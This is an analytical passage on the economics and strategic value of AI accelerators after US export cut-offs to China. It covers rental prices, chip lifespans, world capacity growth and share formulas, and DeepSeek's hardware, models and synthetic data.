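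These replies show that old chips can stay in use, but they may earn much less than they used to. Zeoli calculated earnings for an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes its share of the server and network. If customers rented it 70% of the time, it would have earned $32,500 after running costs in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. At the contract rents of early 2026, it would earn about $12,000 in each of the next three years.

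On these numbers, six years isn't too long an estimate of the chip's earning life, but equal yearly depreciation charges don't match its income. The chip would earn half its six-year income in the first two years and recover its cost during the second year. If rents in China were similar, chips there would already have recovered their cost by the time of a US cut-off two years after delivery.

### When owners retire a chip that still works

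An owner with spare power and space should keep a chip running for as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Zeoli estimates that an A100 costs about $0.05 an hour in electricity and $0.36 an hour in data-centre space. It rents for $1.02 to $1.58 an hour. The purchase price doesn't affect this decision, because switching the chip off wouldn't recover the money.

The sums change when a data centre has no power to spare, since every old chip then takes up electricity that a better one could use. The owner should compare what each earns per unit of power:

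(r − c) ÷ p for the old chip, and (r′ − c′ − k′) ÷ p′ for the new one,

where r is the hourly rent, c the hourly running cost, p the power the chip draws and k′ the purchase price of the new chip spread over the hours it will work.

Goedecke gives the example of Nvidia's B100, which supposedly uses twice as much power as an A100 but does five times the work. If an A100 rents for $1.30 an hour and customers pay the same for each unit of work, a B100 brings in $6.50 an hour, while two A100s using the same power bring in $2.60. The running costs are about equal, so replacing the A100s is more profitable if the B100's purchase price comes to less than $3.90 per hour of use. An $80,000 chip used 70% of the time for five years would cost about $2.60 per hour of use, so the owner should replace the A100s even though they still work and make money.

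Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* used this reasoning in December 2025 to predict that H100s would stop being worth the power they used. Its author, Mihir Kshirsagar, thought that rents had fallen to little more than running costs, and cited an index on which Blackwell chips were about 25 times as efficient.

Rents were well above running costs. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, put the full cost of an H100 at $1.525 an hour for a weak operator borrowing at 13% interest, and most of that was the cost of buying the chip. An H100 rented for $2.10 an hour at the time of Kshirsagar's article, so a new buyer might have made little money, but an existing owner had good reason to keep renting it out.

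Newer chips don't always do the work more cheaply. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that sells data on computing prices, compared chips on the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only a small part of its network at a time. At September 2026 rents and full use, a million tokens (pieces of text) cost $0.12 to produce on an A100 and $0.27 on the newer H100. The measurements came from different set-ups, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a customer that doesn't need a quick answer may be better off with the older chip.

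Cloud companies have kept their chips for much longer than three years. By Zeoli's count, Google and Microsoft dropped Nvidia's K80 about seven years after its launch, Microsoft dropped the V100 after eight, and Google shut down its last P100s on 21 September 2026 after nine. Zeoli adds none of these chips had stopped working.

### The H100's rental price

H100 rental prices fell by more than half between 2023 and 2025 and then partly recovered. These prices are from Zeoli, except the December 2025 price, which is from Princeton CITP.

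| Date | Price per hour | Type of price |
|---|---:|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8.00 | market rate |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | short-term rental |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | short-term rental |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract |
| 17 December 2025 | $2.10 | rental index |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | short-term rental |

Short-term rentals usually cost more than long contracts, so the prices in the table don't form a single trend. The clearest comparison is between the two one-year contracts, whose price rose 38% in five months. Short-term prices in September were still below those of early 2025.

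Demand for the older A100 grew too. Ornn found that, at the providers it tracks, customers were renting 74% of the A100s on offer in March 2026 and 90% in September. The number on offer also rose 13% over those months, so customers were renting about 37% more A100s by September, even though the short-term price had risen 20%. This was the opposite of what Kshirsagar had expected.

In August 2026 CoreWeave disclosed an A100 contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that older chips were renting for at least as much as they did years ago, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. That may be true of some of CoreWeave's contracts, but it isn't true of the wider market. Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for an A100 in 2020, about three times the 2026 rent.

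The contract is good evidence that a customer expects the A100 design to be useful in 2029, but weaker evidence that a single chip will work for nine years. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, so some of CoreWeave's could be only five years old when the contract ends.

The rent for an old chip can rise even as the chip falls further behind new ones, because rent depends on the supply of computing and the demand for it. Suppose a country owns 100,000 of the world's million H100s, and each rents for $2.00 an hour. Two years later the world has the equivalent of 4 million H100s, but demand has grown even faster and the rent is $2.50. The country's chips earn 25% more, but its share of world capacity has fallen from 10% to 2.5%.

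### Would a buyer that can't get new chips run old ones longer?

Owners retire working chips mainly because they can get better ones, and a cut-off removes that reason. Oak Ridge could have kept running Titan, but it had the money and permission to build something better. Goedecke argues that AI companies short of money would keep their old chips for six years or more, and a country that can't import new ones is in a similar position. It would keep an old H200 as long as the best chip its own industry could supply did less work for the same power.

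Market prices are a poor guide for such a buyer because they reflect competition from newer chips that the buyer can't get. Ornn puts the hourly rent on a five-year H200 contract at 44% of the rent on a one-month contract, compared with 80% for the A100. These are analysts' estimates, not binding offers, but they suggest that the market expects newer chips to sharply reduce the H200's rent.

Expensive electricity would barely change this. By Zeoli's figures, the price of power would have to rise about 13-fold before an A100 at the bottom of the rental range lost money. A fixed limit on the power supply is a bigger problem, because once domestic chips became more efficient than the old imported ones, the buyer would have to switch off the old chips to free up power for them.

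Keeping enough spare accelerators would be a fairly small problem at Delta's failure rates. An owner of 100,000 H100s would lose about 4,000 in five years, or about 14,000 at the top of the range, and could set some aside at the start as replacements. The owner would also need more spares to keep large training runs going during repairs. Cui and colleagues estimated that a month-long job using all 608 of Delta's H100s would need 31 spares to keep the job available 99.9% of the time.

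The rest of the server could be harder to maintain. In ByteDance's fault records, reproduced by Lablup, network cards, optical cables and the connections between chips and their servers account for about 13% of faults. A server usually holds eight accelerators, so one broken part can put all eight out of use. The owner could take parts from dead servers and would still have the engineers who learned before the cut-off which machines cause trouble. On Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half the times operators took a machine out of large jobs.

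Software support might end before the hardware stops working. In August 2025, eight years after the V100's generation launched, Nvidia dropped it from CUDA, the software that programs use to run on Nvidia GPUs. If Nvidia treats the H200's generation the same way, support will end in about 2030. The chips would still work with older versions of CUDA, but the owner's engineers would have to adapt new models to them without Nvidia's help. If controls blocked software updates as well as chips, support would end sooner, and the owner would also lose the speed improvements that Alpine Macro expects old chips to get from new software.

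## How fast does a fixed stock of accelerators fall behind?

A stock of chips can work for years and still fall behind because others keep buying newer ones. By some measures, a stock that nobody adds to loses half its value in under a year, though by one measure it gains value.

### How long a design stays in frontier training

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware, has measured how long AI companies use a chip design to train the largest models. It calls this the frontier lifespan. The lifespan runs from the design's release until a developer publishes the last known frontier model trained on it. A frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out.

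Epoch combined its databases of notable models and AI hardware, left out chips for home computers, and found 14 chip designs that had trained at least one frontier model. It then dropped any design used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months, since companies might use it again. The gap between consecutive frontier models trained on the same design was shorter than seven months in 95% of cases.

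Five of the twelve remaining designs were Nvidia's V100 or newer, and their median lifespan was 3.9 years (range 2.3 to 4.5). The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch trusts the newer group more because those designs trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, compared with 2.1 for the older ones. When a chip trained so few models, a short lifespan may only mean that it was unpopular. When Epoch counted all notable models instead of just the largest, the median for designs since the V100 fell to 2.1 years, mostly because this added less popular chips.

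The sample of five designs is small. Excluding designs still in use probably makes lifespans look shorter than they are, since the longest-lived designs are the most likely to still be in use. But developers often publish a model weeks or months after training ends, which makes lifespans look slightly longer. Epoch also couldn't identify the hardware behind 24 frontier models, nine of which could have affected the result. The analysis dates from March 2025, but Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, still uses its figures.

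A buyer doesn't get the whole 3.9 years, because the clock starts at the design's release and not at delivery. Nvidia announced the H200 in November 2023, so the design will be about 3.1 years old at the end of 2026. An H200 delivered then would have

3.9 − 3.1 = 0.8 years

of frontier use left at the median, or about ten months. At the top of the range it would have 1.4 years, and at the bottom its time would have run out in early 2026. An H200 delivered in November 2024 had 2.9 years left at the median. The true figure for a late delivery is probably a little higher than the subtraction gives, since the H200 has already outlasted the shortest-lived design in the sample.

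One could also measure from the first sales of the H100, which has the same processor. Epoch AI dates those to the third quarter of 2022, which would already put the processor past the median. But leading companies still want these chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis built by the AI company xAI. Colossus probably had 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic may be using them to run models for customers, which wouldn't count towards the frontier lifespan.

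### Making up for age with numbers

A country that can't buy newer chips could train on more of its old ones instead, so it is limited by how much computing all its chips can do in a reasonable time.

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent each have permission to buy 75,000 Nvidia chips. If these are H200s running at 40% of their top speed of 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, a run of that size would take

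5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (75,000 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 17 million seconds,

or 195 days. Epoch estimates that the computation behind frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. After one more year of that growth, the same chips would need 2.7 years for a frontier run, and the company would have to give up on it or find more chips.

If China could pool all 879,000 chips that the US approved for sale, it could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 17 days. A run five times larger would take 83 days, and one 25 times larger would take more than a year. A stock over ten times as big therefore stays useful for frontier training only about a year and a half longer. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a slightly slower growth rate, 4.2-fold a year since 2018, which would add a few months.

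The growth of the largest data centres shows how quickly a fixed stock of accelerators has fallen behind. By Epoch AI's count, the largest in August 2024 had the computing capacity of 80,000 H100s. A company with 75,000 H200s in one place would almost have matched it. The largest had the capacity of 200,000 H100s by February 2025 and 300,000 by June, so within ten months the same H200s would have had a quarter of the capacity of the largest data centre. Since then, the largest data centre's capacity has doubled about every seven months. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend accelerators, has 7% of the capacity of xAI's Colossus 2, the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

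### How fast chips improve

Estimates of how quickly the best chips get faster agree closely. Epoch AI estimates that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, and Pilz and colleagues found the same rate in leading AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubles every 1.43 years, or grows 1.62-fold a year. At 1.6-fold a year, a new chip is about ten times as fast as a five-year-old one.

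A chip sold in 2026 could fall behind more slowly than one sold in 2020 did, because some of the past gains came from using less precise numbers, and that source of gains may be running out. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles how many operations a chip can do. AI companies have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch thinks there is little room to go further.

Energy efficiency matters to an owner with a fixed power supply, and it improves more slowly. Epoch gives two inconsistent figures, 40% a year and a doubling every 2.7 years (29% a year). Its example supports the lower figure, since Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Pilz and colleagues found 34% a year for whole supercomputers. At that rate, new chips do 2.4 times as much computation per watt as old ones after three years and 4.3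 times as much after five. By the end of 2031, an owner of H200s would therefore need about four times as much electricity as a rival with new chips for the same computation. China could probably supply that for a stock of this size, because 879,000 chips at 700 watts each draw about 0.6 gigawatts, or roughly 1.2 gigawatts with the rest of the data centre.

### How fast world capacity grows

World capacity grows faster than performance per chip because factories also make more chips each year. Epoch estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, three times the total a year earlier. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity had since grown 2.6-fold in a year. IFP's forecast for Nvidia chips alone works out to growth of about 2.7-fold a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2026.

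According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. These figures measure new capacity, not total capacity, but if additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too. Growth in total capacity of around 2.5-fold a year is therefore a reasonable estimate for the near future.

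For these figures, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100-equivalents by its top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, which ignores memory. It doesn't subtract retired chips, and it counts chips on delivery, though many may not be running until a quarter or two later. At the end of 2025, the capacity in operation was probably 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents.

The world's AI capacity has grown faster by a measure that includes memory and the links between chips. Epoch calculated that capacity to run AI agents, which need a lot of memory for long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in the year when computing power alone grew 2.6-fold. An imported stock would lose its share of that capacity faster than its share of computing power, although each H200 would start with a larger share than an H100 because it has more memory.

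### The share formula

Suppose a country has a stock of C accelerators when the cut-off comes, and world capacity is W. Each year the stock loses a fraction f of its chips, and world capacity multiplies by g. After t years the stock is C(1 − f)ᵗ and world capacity is Wgᵗ. Dividing one by the other gives the stock's share of world capacity:

S(t) = S(0) × ((1 − f) ÷ g)ᵗ

The time it takes for the share to halve is

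ln 2 ÷ (ln g − ln(1 − f)).

Taking f as 1%, slightly more than the replacement rate for H100s on the Delta cluster, gives these results:

| Yearly growth of world capacity (g) | Time for share to halve | Part of original share left after 3 years |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.2 | 3.6 years | 56% |
| 1.3 | 2.5 years | 44% |
| 2 | 1.0 year | 12% |
| 2.6 | 0.7 years | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.6 years | 3.6% |

The failure rate hardly affects how fast the stock's share of the world total shrinks while the world is buying chips quickly, but it matters much more when growth is slow. If 9% of the chips broke each year, the share's halving time would fall from 0.62 to 0.58 years at g = 3, and from 3.6 to 2.5 years at g = 1.2.

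### What 879,000 chips would amount to

Far fewer than the 879,000 licensed chips seem to have reached mainland China, but suppose all of them arrived by the end of 2026 and each counts as one H100-equivalent.

World capacity would be about 52 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 if the 2.6-fold growth held all year. Epoch's trade data suggest that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

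Smuggling makes China's capacity harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts legal imports and domestic production at about 1.2 million, for a total of around 1.9 million. This is consistent with the 10% share and with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which gives Chinese companies just over 5% of the world total, excluding smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues found a higher Chinese share, 15%, but their data cover only large supercomputers and 10–20% of world capacity.

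Adding the 630,000 that IFP expected China to make in 2026 would bring China's total to about 2.5 million by the end of the year, excluding new smuggling and other imports. If China instead kept 10% of the world total, it would have 5.2 million.

| | Capacity, end of 2025 | 879,000 chips as a percentage | Capacity, end of 2026 | 879,000 chips as a percentage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| World | 20 million | 4.4% | 52 million | 1.7% |
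| United States | 14 million | 6.1% | 37 million | 2.3% |
| China | 1.9 million | 46% | 2.5–5.2 million | 17–35% |

World capacity grew enough during 2026 to cut these chips' share of it by more than half before the last of them could have arrived. If US sales stopped at the end of 2026 and world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the chips' share would fall from 1.7% to 0.6% after one year and 0.09% after three.

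The same chips make up a much larger share of China's own capacity than of the world's, and that share shrinks more slowly. If the lower estimate for 2026 is right, China's other capacity grew by about a third in a year. At that rate, the licensed chips would take 2.3 years to fall to half their current size relative to the rest. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The imported chips would still affect what a Chinese company could run long after they had become a negligible share of the world total.

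If the US government wants to keep its lead over China, it should use the American figure, which shows the chips losing strategic value quickly. The Chinese figure is the better guide if the concern is what China can do, regardless of the US lead.

### When the rest of the world slows down

All of this assumes that the rest of the world keeps buying chips at a very high rate. Epoch estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US economic output, but says rapid growth is not guaranteed after that. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production now limits how fast companies can add capacity, and that new factories take years to build.

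Even if spending stopped growing, world computing capacity would eventually grow about 30% a year, because each dollar buys about 30% more computing every year. An imported stock would then take two and a half years to lose half its share of that capacity, instead of about eight months.

A limit on production would have a larger effect. If an international agreement held annual additions to capacity at their 2026 level (32 million H100-equivalents on the estimates above), world capacity would go from 52 million to 84 million in the first year, then to 116 million and 148 million. The imported chips would lose half their share in 1.6 years, but the next halving would take 3.3 years and the one after that 6.5. By the fourth year, world capacity would be growing about 1.2-fold a year, even though production had not fallen.

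If the agreement stopped production altogether, the imported stock would keep its share indefinitely, as long as chips in other countries broke at the same rate. The frontier lifespan of its design would probably also get longer, because nobody would have newer ones to buy. A cap on the size of training runs, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would remove much of the reason to switch to newer chips.

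This is a problem for anyone who wants to offer chips as an inducement to join such an agreement. The case for finished chips as a safe concession relies on the rest of the world outgrowing them, and the agreement would slow or stop that growth. If a country receives a batch of chips when it joins and leaves three years later, and world capacity has grown 1.2-fold a year under the agreement, the batch still has 56% of its original share of that capacity. Without the agreement, at 2.6-fold growth, it would have 5.5%. The country would leave with ten times the share expected from 2026's growth rate, and the other members would need time to restart their factories.

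### Old chips and better algorithms

Share of world capacity is a poor measure if the danger is a fixed task, such as training a model that can help to design a weapon. If better algorithms make each chip a times as productive at the task every year, then after t years the stock can do

((1 − f) × a)ᵗ

times as much of it as at the start.

Prices give a rough idea of *a*. Epoch found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* describes a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. Better hardware explains about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing that out of the two low-end figures, 3.3-fold and 9-fold, leaves roughly 2.5-fold to 7-fold a year. Some of that comes from competition and thinner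 profit margins, and running models efficiently isn't the same as training them efficiently. Still, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that both are improving fast enough for smaller, cheaper models to match today's frontier quickly.

Taking a as 3, a company with 75,000 H200s that needs 195 days to train a model like Grok 4 today would need

195 ÷ (0.99 × 3) ≈ 66 days

after one year and 22 days after two. Over those two years, its share of world capacity would fall by 86% if the world kept growing 2.6-fold a year. The same chips would have become far less important in the race to build the best model and nine times better at building a model as good as Grok 4. A government that judged the sale by share would think the risk had almost gone.

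The recipient might not get the full benefit of new methods. Leading companies keep many of their methods secret, and a country with less computing can run fewer experiments to rediscover them. Some new methods also need hardware that older chips lack. Nvidia first added hardware support for 4-bit and 6-bit arithmetic in its Blackwell generation, so an H200 can store a model in 4-bit form to save memory but gets no extra speed from doing so.

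Better algorithms also help a country's other chips, which limits the residual advantage. If a country could soon do the task without the imports, all they gave it was an earlier start. Suppose the imports multiply its capacity by m, and its other capacity grows h-fold a year. The imports then bring forward the date when it can do the task by

ln m ÷ ln(a × h) years.

For China at the end of 2026, adding 879,000 chips to 2.5 million makes m about 1.35. If its other capacity grows by a third each year and a is 3, the head start is about two and a half months. With no progress in algorithms, it would be about a year. These figures apply to a task big enough to need most of the country's accelerators. But a company that had 25,000 H100-equivalents of its own and imported 75,000 would have an m of 4 and a head start of about a year, unless it could otherwise borrow or rent chips from other Chinese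 companies.

Imported accelerators may give only a very short head start on a task that one copy of a model can do. Epoch found that open models small enough to run on a home graphics card catch up with frontier performance within a year. After that, nobody needs an imported H200 to run one copy of a model that capable. A large stock of H200s can still run many copies at once, and those copies become more capable each time the owner downloads or trains a better model.

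## What do accelerators leave behind once they are obsolete?

Companies use accelerators to train models, generate data and run experiments, and they keep the results after they switch the chips off, so a count of surviving chips leaves these out. Ending chip sales doesn't remove the results, but they may not be worth much a few years later. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that publishes detailed papers and has been through two American cut-offs of chip sales.

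### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and over 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies had that many, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and the speed of their links to other chips, including the A100 and the H100. Officials expected Chinese companies to fall back on the V100, from 2017, but Nvidia soon offered them the H800. The H800 is an H100 with slower links, 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). It had been on the market for almost seven months, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, when a second rule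 stopped its sale in October 2023. If DeepSeek bought its H800s legally, it must have done so in 2023.

DeepSeek's best-known models came out more than a year after that. It trained the language model V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about eight weeks with all the chips running. R1, released in January 2025, works through a problem in many steps before it answers. DeepSeek first tested the method on a smaller model using A100s, then used 512 H800s for less than twelve days, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1.

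V3 might not even have needed the H800s. A training run takes about six operations for each active parameter (a number in the model that takes part in the calculation) and each token of text. For V3 that comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC*, describe the 10,000-A100 cluster that the company built in 2021, and measured 220 trillion 16-bit operations a second per chip. At a third of that speed, the cluster would need

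3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (10,000 × 7.3 × 10¹³) ≈ 4.5 million seconds,

or 52 days. It would probably have taken longer in practice, because the cluster has two halves with few links between them, and DeepSeek had other work for those chips. Still, on this estimate, chips from before the first cut-off could have trained a model close to the frontier two years after it.

### Did DeepSeek use only the chips it names?

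American officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s, obtained after the controls began. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer own 50,000 Hopper chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. IFP thinks DeepSeek used H20s as well as H800s to train V3 and R1, but the company's own papers list H800s.

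V3's design supports DeepSeek's account, because many of its features suit chips with slow links. But as CSIS points out, this shows that DeepSeek had H800s without ruling out other chips. If SemiAnalysis is right, V3's 2,048 chips were about 4% of the company's Hoppers. Many of the others could have run the experiments that the $5.6 million training cost leaves out. V3 would then be the product of a much larger, partly smuggled stock, and so weaker evidence of what a fixed legal stock can do.

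DeepSeek probably trained its next major model, V4, on chips that the United States has never allowed China to buy. V4 came out in April 2026, and in November Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported traces of Blackwell chips in it. Before training starts, a program fills a model with random numbers in a pattern that depends partly on how many cores the chip has. The investigators recovered traces of those numbers from the finished model and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. Their method gave the correct hardware, according to the developers' own statements, for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

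The fingerprint shows which chip the model started on, so the model was probably, but not certainly, trained on the same chip. It doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the export rules. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger version of V4 needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months.

DeepSeek thus kept building strong models with its old chips for over a year after the cut-off, but it seems to have found newer chips for its next generation of models. Not all other Chinese companies have done the same. The newest models that the investigators could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three others still matched Hopper.

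### Model weights and synthetic data

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. The file doesn't wear out, copying it costs almost nothing, and cutting off accelerator imports doesn't take it away. By September 2025, people had downloaded the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model 10.9 million times, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

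A model's lead over its rivals is much shorter. When DeepSeek released V4, it claimed first place among open models, which anyone can download. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company put itself three to six months behind the best closed models. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that by late October Moonshot, another Chinese company, had announced an open model that scored higher than every earlier one, so V4 held first place for six months at most.

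An overtaken model can still save a lot of computing as a starting point for further training. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, which took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of what V3 had taken. Chinese developers can also do this later training on domestic chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of V4 on Huawei's Ascend machines. A country could therefore use imported chips for the most demanding step and keep improving the model on its own chips after imports are cut off.

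Weights are only useful to someone with chips to run them, so cutting off the supply of chips can limit how many copies of a model run, though it can't remove the model. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that an H800 generates about 1,850 tokens a second with DeepSeek's models. If each user gets 20 tokens a second, one chip serves about 90 people at a time, and a million people at once need about 11,000 chips. When R1 attracted many new users to DeepSeek in early 2025, the service kept failing and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it had too few chips.

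Synthetic data is text that one model generates to train another. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to create the data for fine-tuning R1, about ten hours' work for its 512 H800s. It also used 800,000 samples to train six smaller models built on open models from Alibaba and Meta. A model from the R1 series helped train V3 to reason, and R1 itself was built from V3's base model. Such gains can compound because each model generates better training data for the next.

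Old synthetic data loses most of its value once a better model can generate new data cheaply. A company can also collect data from someone else's model. OpenAI suspects DeepSeek of doing this, and CSIS finds the evidence quite strong, since early DeepSeek models often told users that they were ChatGPT. Chinese companies would have had this source even without imported accelerators, so only part of the value of their synthetic data is a lasting advantage from those accelerators.

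### Research results and practical experience

DeepSeek's V3 took 2.8 million GPU-hours to train on H800s. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 31 million on the better H100 and performed about as well or worse, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). One reason V3 needed fewer hours is a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the network. V4 kept that design and added others. On a million-token text, it needs 27% as much computation per new token as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2.

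Savings like these compound. If one method cuts the computing for a task to a third and a later one halves it again, the task needs a sixth of the original amount, on old chips or new ones. After a cut-off, the company keeps every method it has already found, but it will have fewer chips for finding new ones.

As a lead over rivals, the same methods can expire on the day of publication. DeepSeek has described nearly all of its methods in papers, and CSIS expects American companies to gain more from them because they have far more chips. Even a secret method loses its edge as others improve. CSIS cites Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, a secret method that cuts it k-fold is worth a lead of

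ln k ÷ ln 3 years,

which is one year for a threefold saving and about two for a tenfold one.

Practical experience is harder for rivals to copy. DeepSeek built its 2021 cluster from a cheaper version of the A100 with slower connections. Each server had 83% of the performance of Nvidia's standard machine at 60% of the price, but engineers had to write their own software to move data between chips and recover from faults. More than half of the 52 people listed on the paper by An and colleagues are also listed on the V3 report, and V4's training software builds on V3's. Skills the company first developed on A100s have therefore lasted through two changes of hardware.

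Some of that experience was useful only for one chip. To cope with the H800's slow links, DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage communication, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the law and economics think tank ICLE. An owner of chips with faster links would have less need to do this. But DeepSeek's V4 uses a method that moves data while the chip is calculating. DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware, and it made the model run 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. Engineers who learned this method on imported chips can use it on domestic ones.

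### Money and chip design

Income from imported chips can also fund the owner's next purchases. On Zeoli's figures, an H100 bought in late 2023 would earn about $61,000 more than its price over six years. If 75,000 H200s in China each earned the same surplus, the total would be $4.6 billion, or between a quarter and a half of the cost of a new fab.

A cut-off doesn't take away money already earned, but it limits what that money can buy. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company wasn't short of money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". It can still buy Chinese chips. Liang has told investors that training on more domestic chips is a priority and that Huawei might start deliveries in the fourth quarter, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. Earnings from American accelerators could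 therefore help pay for the Chinese chips that replace them.

AI help with chip design could leave behind something even more lasting, because every later wafer would carry the improvement. A stock of accelerators used this way would act much like a chipmaking tool. IFP expected China to make the equivalent of 630,000 H100s in 2026. If models running on imported chips helped engineers get 10% more computing out of the same wafers, China would gain the equivalent of 63,000 H100s every year. That is almost as many as the 75,000 H200s that Alibaba has permission to buy.

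So far there is little public evidence of such a gain in China. DeepSeek's V4 paper includes advice for hardware makers, but the advice comes from the company's engineers, not from AI designing chips. For example, DeepSeek calculates that a chip running V4 needs one gigabyte a second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations a second, and that chip area used for faster links is mostly wasted. Huawei and Nvidia could both use this advice.

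A better chip design also has to be one that the factory can make. CSIS expects that without EUV machines, Huawei and SMIC will stay at 7 nanometres, or a flawed 5-nanometre process, for many years. AI could help them get more out of that node, but it wouldn't supply the EUV machines.

### What if the decisive years come first?

All these products matter less if the contest over AI is settled before the chips are obsolete. This could happen if AI becomes able to do most research itself, or gives one country a lasting military lead, while an imported accelerator is still at the frontier. The chip's later loss of value would then be irrelevant.

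ICLE says the effect of chip export controls depends on how soon the decisive period comes. If it is two or three years away, denying China chips limits how much advanced AI it can run during that period. If it is ten or more years away, China will probably have its own chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue and sped up China's chipmaking efforts. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, who doubts that chip controls will work in the long run, would drop them and tighten controls on chipmaking tools.

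The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). This means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

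The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR thinks AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this the forecasters calculated that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, that speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November in the most aggressive version of their own model.

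The forecast depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true value were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The forecasters also couldn't settle on why their model had been wrong. But when they extended current trends in several other ways, they got dates between early 2027 and mid-2028.

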